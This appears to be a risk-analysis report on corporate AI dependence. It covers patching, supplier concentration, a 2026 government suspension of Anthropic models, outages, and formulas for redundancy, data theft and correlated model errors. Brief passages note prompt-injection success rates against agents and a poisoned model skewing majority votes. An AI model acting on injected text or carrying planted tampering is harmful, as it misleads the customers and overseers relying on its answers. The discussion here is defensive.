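Most organisations fix flaws too slowly for this. Paubox, which sells secure email, reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one fully was 43 days.

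On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster and let the others wait. Agencies must fix any flaw that meets all four of the order's risk criteria within three days and check whether anyone has already used it to break in, CyberScoop reports. This appears practical, since only 1% of the flaws CISA examined at one large agency needed fixing within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Paubox. The order does not bind private companies, but they can sort their own flaws in the same way.

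Fast patching partly conflicts with PyPI's advice to wait before installing new packages. If a company exempts urgent security fixes from the wait, as PyPI suggests, someone has to confirm that each exempted release really is one.

Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode pointed out that a rise in published software flaws does not show that attackers are succeeding more often. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used program curl, told Reuters that the bugs AI finds can be unusual and difficult to exploit. The evidence that AI speeds up the search for flaws is much stronger than the evidence that it has increased the damage from attacks.

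Defenders also use AI to look for flaws. Wiz used Anthropic's Claude Code to find the ones in LiteLLM. After the July break-in, OpenAI used its own models to check its infrastructure for weaknesses. In May, The Next Web reported that Google had discovered a flaw that criminals had found with AI, and had worked with the software's maker to prevent a planned mass attack.

AI models that find vulnerabilities may favour defenders in the long run, because a software maker can use them to search its own code before releasing it. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to attack than ever, after a risky period in which older software is still full of flaws. Both predictions are plausible, though deSouza is an executive who sells security products at Google and has a commercial interest in them. A customer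 benefits only once it installs the improved software, so a company that takes 43 days to apply a fix could be worse off for some time.

### What to do first with little money

The order below is a judgement, because the evidence does not rank the steps directly. Ordinary break-ins come before prompt injection because stolen keys have already led to serious breaches, while the web injections that Chen and colleagues collected, used as written, worked on at most 4% of tasks. A company whose agent can already make payments or send messages on its own should start with the third step.

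1. Take gateways and model servers off the public internet where possible, replace default keys and cancel any key that may have leaked. This costs very little, and nearly one in ten of the gateways Wiz scanned needed it. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a leaked key that nobody had cancelled.
2. Install urgent fixes within three days on anything strangers can reach, and let minor ones wait. Attackers may need only hours, but CISA's example suggests that few flaws are this urgent.
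3. Remove every tool and data source that an agent does not need, especially if it reads text from strangers. This limits the damage even when an injection succeeds, as rewritten ones did on 31% to 95% of tasks.
4. Require approval for acts that nobody can undo, keep logs and give someone the authority to stop an agent. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test, and they decided that they did not need to stop it.
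5. Add a filter last. A small one costs little to run, but it produces false alarms that someone has to deal with, and a patient attacker may still get past it.

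## Where AI supply is concentrated and how it gets cut off

Even if a company keeps every attacker out, it can lose its AI service because a supplier has a technical failure, goes bankrupt or is ordered to stop. The harm depends largely on how many other suppliers could take over, and for some parts of an AI system, no other supplier could.

### Shares layer by layer

The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. TSMC and a few rivals use these machines to make chips that other companies design. AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough for AI work.

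The table's figures for these three layers are industry estimates for 2025. Those for accelerators and computing capacity come from the research group Epoch AI. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports the figure for cloud services, a count by Synergy Research Group. The figure for models, which is the least reliable, comes from the website Parameter, which cites the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower.

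| Layer | Leading suppliers | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | All |
| Contract chip making | TSMC | About 70% of revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | Over 60% of AI computing capacity |
| Ownership of AI computing capacity | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 |
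| Cloud services of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 67% of spending in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Models | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | 82% of visits to leading AI sites in March 2026 |

Nvidia's share depends on what one counts. Gambacorta and Shreeti put it at over 90% of the market for specialised chips in about 2024, well above Epoch AI's figure of 60%. The gap is probably due mostly to Google and Amazon, which design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Those chips add to the world's computing capacity, but few are for sale, so a company that wants to install its own accelerators has less choice than one would expect from Epoch AI's figure.

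The leading cloud providers are taking business mainly from one another. Google's market share rose three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and Amazon's fell three, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time.

Market positions change fastest among models. ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from 66% in July 2025 to 50% in March 2026. Visits are a poor measure of business use, however. Claude received only 10% of them, but Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and much of that use doesn't involve visiting a website.

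### Why there are so few suppliers

Gambacorta and Shreeti attribute the concentration to high fixed costs, economies of scale, the difficulty of switching, and big technology companies' expansion across layers. The effect of fixed costs is simple arithmetic. If a company spends F before it can sell anything and then c on each unit, its average cost for q units is

F/q + c

which falls as q grows. The $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026 was four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. The research computing came to about 60 cents for every dollar of revenue. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend about $6 per dollar to match it.

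Fixed costs may not protect the leading AI firms forever. Gambacorta and Shreeti mention DeepSeek, which reportedly trained a strong model for far less than GPT-4 cost. They also count more than 300 foundation models on the market, although a handful of firms dominate it.

Switching suppliers is expensive for different reasons at each layer. Programmers have spent years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for its chips, and would have to adapt it to run on another maker's chips. Cloud providers charge customers to move data out and offer tools that work only on their own systems.

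Google is the clearest example of a company that has expanded across layers. It designs accelerators, runs a cloud, trains its own models and puts them into products that billions of people use. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its own chips. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a loop in which cloud capacity and private data help a company build better models, and people's use of those models produces more data for the next ones.

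Big technology companies also finance the developers that rent their machines. In 2023 they supplied 67% of the money that generative AI start-ups raised, sometimes on condition that the start-up use the investor's cloud. Gambacorta and Shreeti cite Microsoft's deal with OpenAI as an example of such exclusivity. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deal has since loosened and that OpenAI now also serves its models on Google Cloud.

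### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first company's share as a fraction of the market, and so on. The HHI is 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n companies of equal size. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. If one company has 70% of a market and three others have 10% each, the HHI is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52.

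The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. In the example it is about 1.9, so this four-company market is about as concentrated as one split equally between two companies. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.18, equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized companies.

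Cen and colleagues applied the index to a map of the AI industry. They ran monthly Google searches for news about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations, such as who supplies, funds or works with whom. The map covers November 2022 to October 2026 and contains 4,520 organisations after filtering. They calculated the HHI using only established ties between companies.

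| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.012 | 83 |

Computing and hardware is the most concentrated part of the network, measured by share of reported relationships rather than sales. A contract worth billions counts the same as a small pilot project, and a relationship counts again each month the press mentions it. Cen and colleagues expect concentration to be higher when measured by revenue.

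If Nvidia provides at least 60% of AI computing capacity, its share alone contributes at least 0.36 to an HHI for accelerators. That market is therefore equivalent to at most 2.8 equal-sized companies, compared with 18 for the whole network, which also includes cloud companies and chip buyers. The lower number is more relevant to a company choosing an accelerator.

Counting a company's business ties can also hide a bottleneck. Cen and colleagues grouped companies that often deal with one another, then counted each company's ties outside its group. In computing and hardware, Nvidia has 165 such ties and TSMC only 27, although Nvidia cannot ship its accelerators unless TSMC makes them. TSMC has few direct customers, but they include almost every important chip designer. Ranking companies by how far up the supply chain they are puts TSMC at the top.

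The map is poor evidence on whether the industry is becoming more concentrated. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, because three measures have risen: the Gini coefficient (0 if all companies have equal shares, close to 1 if one has everything), the share of the top 10% of companies, and 1/HHI (the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index). But a rise in 1/HHI means that concentration has fallen.

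The number of companies, the Gini coefficient and 1/HHI can all rise together when many small companies join a market. Suppose a market goes from two equal companies to three with 30% each and ten with 1% each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.67 because ten of the companies are so small, but 1/HHI also rises, from 2 to 3.7. A buyer now has three large suppliers to choose from instead of two, even though the companies are less equal.

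### A government order

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order that took both models offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

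A developer cannot easily apply such a rule to only some users. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but doesn't reveal their nationality, and the insurer's API key may serve hundreds of claims handlers of various nationalities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, a similar order in future might affect only the people it names.

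Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after about 18 days offline. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible", so customers who bought Fable through a cloud may have waited longer.

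The restored Fable also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a filter against the technique that had alarmed the government, and acknowledged that the filter would block harmless programming requests more often. The older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. A company that had tested Fable on its own code before 12 June would have had to test it again.

The case was a fairly mild test of dependence. Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it, and Anthropic's older models kept running throughout. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would do much more harm.

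At the administration's request, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A customer that turned to OpenAI for a replacement in late June could have used its older models but probably not its newest.

### A ban on one customer's side

One customer can also lose the right to use a model that is still running. In March 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk. Bove reports that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department had to start replacing Claude even though it still worked as well as before. A defence contractor can face the same problem if its customer bans a tool it uses on the contract.

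A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that runs its own model has that ability, so the government could make a similar argument about OpenAI or Google.

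### Cloud outages

Technical failures are much more common than bans and usually much shorter. Three large ones occurred within a month in late 2025.

On 20 October a fault in Amazon's automatic system for managing internet addresses left an important database service in Northern Virginia without a working address. Other Amazon services depended on that database, so the failure spread, and Amazon needed about 15 hours to restore everything. Many companies' services went down, including the AI search service Perplexity. On 29 October a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud for about eight hours and affected some of Microsoft's own Copilot tools.

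The outage on 18 November began at Cloudflare, a supplier that many AI customers would not have thought of. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and screens it for attacks. A file that its software uses to recognise bots grew beyond the size limit, which crashed the software on machines around the world. ChatGPT and Claude were both hard to reach for about three hours, although rival developers run them in different data centres and their models and accelerators had not failed.

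A year has 8,760 hours, so a service that promises 99.9% availability may be down for almost nine of them.

| Interruption | Approximate length | Availability over a year with no other failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours | 99.97% |
| Azure, October 2025 | 8 hours | 99.91% |
| Amazon, October 2025 | 15 hours | 99.83% |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | 18 days | 95% |

These figures cover single events, and an AI service also has failures of its own. Developers publish availability figures on their status pages, but these can be too favourable because slow answers or scattered errors may count only partly or not at all. For the insurer, a model that takes two minutes to answer while a caller waits is effectively unavailable. A customer can measure availability better by recording how many of its own requests fail or take too long.

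### Physical damage

Cloud providers guard against physical damage by dividing each region into separate sites, so that a fire at one does not stop the others, but a war can damage several sites at once. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Customers can do this quickly only if they already have copies of their data elsewhere.

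Accidents can be just as destructive where no second site exists. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 public systems. It also destroyed an online drive that held civil servants' files and had no outside backup.

Damage further up the supply chain takes longer to affect users and longer to repair. An earthquake in southern Taiwan in January 2025 ruined some of the chips that TSMC was making and cost the company about $160 million. Existing accelerators kept running, so AI services continued as usual. If TSMC's factories closed for a year, the insurer's assistant would probably still work the next morning. But developers could not add machines or replace worn-out ones, and new chip factories would take years to build.

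### Bankruptcy, higher prices and retired models

Small suppliers are the most likely to go bankrupt. Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company once valued at more than $1 billion, sold AI-assisted app development. It entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash, and its customers had to find out whether they could still access the software they had paid for.

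No leading model developer has gone bankrupt, but the largest have taken on very large obligations. According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. In June 2026 it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). These reserves make a sudden collapse unlikely, but the company's long-term survival depends on continued growth.

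Higher prices can make a supplier unaffordable even when supply is not interrupted. In January 2026 Amazon raised its prices for reserved blocks of Nvidia accelerators by about 15%. Prices for ordinary computer memory more than doubled between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, as the three main makers moved production to high-bandwidth memory. Buyers had almost no other suppliers. Competition is stronger among AI model providers, and Anthropic warns investors that it may have to lower its prices.

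A supplier can also change its other terms. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use it within their normal allowance for only a week, then had to buy extra credits. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, so companies whose rules forbid this cannot use the model.

Retirement is the one interruption customers can be almost sure of, because developers regularly withdraw old models to free computing power for new ones. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, announced in April that it would remove the model from its API, and did so in July. Customers had three months to move to another model, which is enough for a simple application but tight for one that needs extensive testing. ChatGPT users got no such notice in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 overnight. After users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users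 within days. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

A customer that runs an open-weight model itself can keep using it after the developer retires it, and avoids most changes of terms, because nobody can withdraw a copy the customer already has. The customer still needs accelerators to run the model.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals about dependence

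AI companies often depend on each other. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives the most detailed public account of this at a leading developer. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's cloud computing suppliers, also handled 47% of its sales in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026).

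That share had grown from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article relaying Reuters' reading of an earlier, confidential draft. The two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of sales they made for Anthropic, or $351 million over the year. At the end of 2025, they were also collecting 60% of the money customers owed Anthropic. A dispute with either company could therefore delay Anthropic's income as well as reduce its computing capacity.

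Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage because the clouds' sales networks reach more customers than it could easily reach alone. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, many of those customers could buy it directly, so Anthropic would not lose all of those sales. It might find Amazon's computing harder to replace. Four companies (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI) account for about $390 billion of the $475 billion in cloud commitments.

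Its dependence on individual customers has fallen. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, but in 2026 none has provided more than 10%, and the five largest together have provided about a quarter. McEachran puts the clouds' share, which has not fallen, at 48% for January to September 2026, but the accounts in the October filing end in June, so the figure probably covers only the first half of the year.

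The cloud companies would also suffer if Anthropic failed, because they are building data centres in the expectation of revenue that it has committed to pay them. Rijo reports that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its advertising business. The cloud companies therefore have a strong reason to keep Anthropic supplied. But if accelerators ran short, Amazon and Google would have to choose between providing them to Anthropic and using them for their own competing models.

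Customers that buy a model through their cloud provider take on some of this dependence. If the insurer keeps its claims files on Amazon's cloud and buys Claude there too, it has one contract and one bill, and the files don't have to go to another company's data centre. But a long Amazon outage or a dispute over the account could cut it off from both.

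## How a second supplier changes the risk of outage, tampering and theft

The insurer could lose access to both its model and its files through one contract, and a second supplier could reduce that risk. How much it helps depends on how often the two suppliers fail together, and a supplier that could take over the work could also leak it. A few short formulas show the size of these effects when suppliers are interchangeable, meaning that each could do the whole job and the customer could switch between them immediately.

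### Hours without service

Suppose each supplier is down for a fraction q of the time. If their failures have nothing to do with one another, two suppliers are down together for q × q of the time, and n suppliers for

q^n

With q = 1%, a single supplier is down for 87.6 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Two would be down together for 53 minutes and three for about half a minute.

Real suppliers share some of their weaknesses. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several of them, such as the Cloudflare fault that made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach in November 2025. Let β be the share of each supplier's downtime that comes from such events. Each supplier is then down for βq of the time because of shared events and for (1−β)q because of its own troubles. The customer has no service during a shared event, or when all the separate failures happen to coincide. Together these take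 up about

βq + ((1−β)q)^n

of the time. The formula is approximate because it counts some overlapping failures twice, which hardly matters when q is small. Engineers have used this simplification, the beta-factor model, since the 1970s to judge backup equipment in nuclear plants.

Only the second term shrinks as the customer adds suppliers. If β is 10%, two suppliers leave about 9.5 hours of downtime a year, of which 8.8 come from shared events. A third supplier cuts only 42 minutes, and adding more can't bring the total below 8.8 hours.

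A failed switch does the same damage as an outage that hits both suppliers at once. If the insurer's gateway failed to switch over in one outage out of ten, those failures would add nearly eight hours of downtime to the 9.5.

### Each extra holder of a secret

Theft works the other way round, because the customer needs every supplier to keep the secret. If each has a chance t of losing it in a given year, and thefts are independent, all n suppliers keep it with probability (1−t)^n. The chance that at least one loses it is therefore

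1 − (1−t)^n

With t = 2%, adding a second supplier nearly doubles the risk, and the third adds almost as much again.

| Suppliers | Hours down a year, independent failures | Hours down a year, β = 10% | Chance of theft in a year, t = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 3.96% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 8.8 | 5.88% |

Shared weaknesses slightly reduce this penalty. If a tenth of the theft risk came from attacks that hit both suppliers at once, the risk with two suppliers would be 3.8% instead of 3.96%. If every theft hit both, the secret would be no more likely to be stolen with two suppliers than with one.

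The formula matters most for a secret that is useful only as a whole, such as model weights. A developer that stores its weights in two clouds can have the full set stolen from either one. The insurer can divide its claims files between two model developers, so that a leak at one exposes only half of them. This nearly doubles its chance of suffering some leak, but the average share of its files that leaks each year stays at 2%. If it sends every file to both developers, the average rises to 3.96%.

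The second supplier may also be less careful than the first. If its yearly chance of a breach is 5%, the combined risk is 6.9%, and most of that comes from a supplier the customer may use only a few days a year.

### The breach at OpenAI's analytics supplier

In the theft formula, n is the number of parties that hold the secret, including suppliers that could never take over the service. In November 2025 an attacker copied data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for OpenAI's API website. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said its own systems were not breached and the attacker got no chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details.

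The loss was small compared with a theft of weights or prompts, though a list of developers' names and addresses is useful for phishing. OpenAI's customers had not chosen Mixpanel, and many had probably never heard of it. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, so for more than two weeks OpenAI could not tell its customers exactly what had leaked.

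OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel. Its models ran as before because they didn't need an analytics service to stay available. A company that wants fewer places where data can leak should therefore start by dropping suppliers of this kind. If 20 suppliers each held a copy of the insurer's customer list and each had a 2% chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 33%. Sending them numbers instead of names would cost the insurer very little.

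### Splitting the work or taking a vote

The harm from tampering depends on how the customer uses its suppliers. Suppose an attacker has poisoned one of the insurer's two models. If the insurer splits its claims evenly, the poisoned model handles half of them. If the poisoned model is only a fallback, it does harm only while the other is down. Splitting the work makes it more likely that tampering affects some of it, but limits how much.

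The insurer could instead send each claim to three models and take the majority answer. Suppose the question is whether to pay, and each model is wrong with probability e. The vote fails if all three are wrong, or if any of the three possible pairs is wrong and the remaining model is right:

3e²(1−e) + e³

If three models each err 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs 2.8% of the time. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because two models must then make the same mistake to outvote the third.

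A vote also limits the damage one corrupted supplier can do. If the poisoned model always gives the wrong answer on the attacker's claims, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two models is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. That is worse than using one unpoisoned model, but much better than relying on the poisoned one.

However, all three suppliers see every file, so the chance of theft in the example rises to 5.88%, and the insurer pays three bills. Comparing answers from two suppliers costs less, but when the answers disagree, someone has to find out which is right.

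Voting also fails if someone has tampered with the evidence the models use. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can fail together when they rely on the same corrupted documents or tools. For example, three models that read an invoice with a falsified amount may all report that amount correctly and recommend paying it.

### When a second supplier pays for itself

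Suppose a second supplier costs the insurer $400,000 a year and a breach would cost $20 million. These figures are invented, like the values of q, β and t. The second supplier raises the chance of a breach by 1.96 percentage points, which adds an expected $392,000 a year, so its true cost is $792,000. It saves 78.1 hours of downtime. It therefore pays for itself if each hour of outage costs more than

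$792,000 / 78.1 ≈ $10,100

An insurer that ignored theft would put this threshold at about $5,100 and might buy a fallback it should do without. A third supplier on the same terms would have to save over $1.1 million per hour, because it would prevent only 42 minutes of outage.

The threshold depends heavily on how many failures the suppliers share.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Hours down with two suppliers | Outage cost per hour above which the second pays |
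|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | $9,100 |
| 10% | 9.5 | $10,100 |
| 30% | 26.7 | $13,000 |
| 50% | 44.0 | $18,200 |
| 90% | 78.8 | $90,500 |

When β is low, an error in estimating it matters little. Raising β from 0% to 10% changes the threshold by only about $1,000. As β rises above 50%, a second supplier soon becomes a poor purchase for most companies.

For a developer, both sides of the calculation are much larger. Anthropic took in about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, or nearly $4 million an hour. If q, β and t had the same values and an outage stopped all its revenue, adding a second cloud would save the company money unless a theft of the weights cost it more than about $15 billion. This leaves out the price of the second cloud and any harm a thief could do to others with the model. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore accept more copies of its weights than would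 be good for everyone.

### Events that stop several suppliers

There seem to be no good published estimates of β for outages of AI services, but a single shared event can account for much of it. The Cloudflare fault lasted about three hours, which is 3% of a year's downtime for a supplier that is down 1% of the time, and about a third for one that is down 0.1% of the time. As suppliers get better at preventing their own failures, shared events make up more of the remaining downtime.

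A customer can roughly estimate β for its own pair of suppliers by sending both a small test request every few minutes, then dividing the hours when both fail by the hours when the first fails. However, a year's record may contain only one or two shared failures, and it would be of little use for estimating the risk from wars or government orders.

The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a report on such shared risks, written with Zurich Insurance Group and published in November 2026. Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026) explains that the report distinguishes concentration risk from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision rules. Correlation is harder to notice because nothing goes offline. Two insurers with different models might wrongly refuse the same kind of claim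 for months before anyone noticed a pattern in the complaints.

The report sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The mildest zone holds limited losses with clear causes, and the worst holds failures whose scale and causes nobody can determine in advance. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it mostly reflects one insurer's view. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the framework gives no probabilities of failure, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) stresses that the researchers did not measure how often such failures occur. The report supports the view that β is above zero but gives no estimate of its size.

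Its main historical example, which did not involve AI, is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. A faulty update to the company's security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in airlines, hospitals and banks, which had little in common except that they had bought the software to make themselves safer.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program, without communicating, from the same specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random test cases.

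Most of the programs were very good, but their failures were far from independent. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together on two of them. The programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the geometry without copying from one another.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the same specification to five coding systems running 23 models, and each model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a first screening of 200 tests. On the million random cases, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical error. They checked whether three points fit inside a circle by drawing the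 circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. Voting eliminated the rare extreme results, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times. But at the 95th percentile (a bad but not extreme result), failures fell only from 429 to 419, because a majority of the programs in those groups shared the same error.

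This result covers one small program, and a larger test was less encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a test of twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement expected if the models had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single model. Versions written by different models did fail together less often than versions written by the same model.

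### How often models make the same mistake

β can also apply when the first model is running but wrong, as the share of its mistakes that the second would repeat. Several studies provide evidence on this share, though each measures it differently.

In the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their judgments with the majority view of 100 people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

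| Study | Models and task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm leaderboard | 71 models, 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer in 60% of shared errors | 33% if models picked wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 models, 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer in 42% of shared errors | 12.7% if models picked wrong answers at random |
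| Kohli | 9 models, 1,000 pairs of sentences | All nine wrong on 51 | Fewer than 1 if independent |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models, 568 forecasting questions | Average error correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong would also tend to pick those. The comparison with humans on forecasting is rough too, because the human figure comes from a separate, older study. But whatever causes the models to agree on wrong answers, that agreement makes a customer's second model less able to correct the first.

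A more useful number for such a customer is the share of the best model's errors that no other model avoids. Three studies publish accuracy figures that can be used to calculate it. In one, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Another, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), covers 15.

| Task | Models | Best model wrong | Every model wrong | Share of the best model's errors that all make |
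|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Chen) | 67 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 32% |
| Difficult programming problems (Chen) | 18 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (Chen) | 52 | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 28.2% | 5.1% | 18% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 9.5% | 1.6% | 17% |

A customer with only two models should expect a higher share, because each extra model in these tests added another chance of a right answer. β for errors is therefore well above the worked case's 10% on most of the tasks. The programming figure is based on only five problems that no model solved, so it could easily be far off.

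The zero for science is misleading because, when dozens of models answer multiple-choice questions, one will often guess correctly. Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the answer options, and there were ten that no model answered correctly. Most business tasks, such as summarising a claim, also have no list of options.

The two models can have much in common despite their different names. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives three reasons: developers train on much of the same public text, build some models from common ancestors by fine-tuning or distillation, and tune their models to the same tests. If, as Anthropic alleges, some Chinese models were distilled from Claude, a customer that pairs Claude with one of them may get less variety than it expects, although nobody seems to have tested this effect.

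Better models also tend to share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that in the Helm data, the accuracy of two models affected their agreement more than whether they came from the same company, while in the HuggingFace data the company mattered more. A customer wants a strong fallback, but strong models have become more alike in what they get wrong.

### What a second opinion is worth

If a company uses one model to check another, the dangerous case is a false claim that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

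p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected if the two models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. When errors are rare and both models are equally good, ρ is close to β.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on five collections of true and false claims. Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Two independent checkers, each with a 10% error rate, would both accept 1% of false claims. With the correlations above, that share would be 4.2% for a pair from one family and 3.3% for a mixed pair. A customer could get the same improvement by staying with one family and cutting each model's error rate from 10% to 8%.

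The advantage of mixing families almost disappeared in practice. With one type of classifier, 8.9% of false claims got past both models in a mixed pair, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Differences in accuracy between individual models far outweighed the effect of family.

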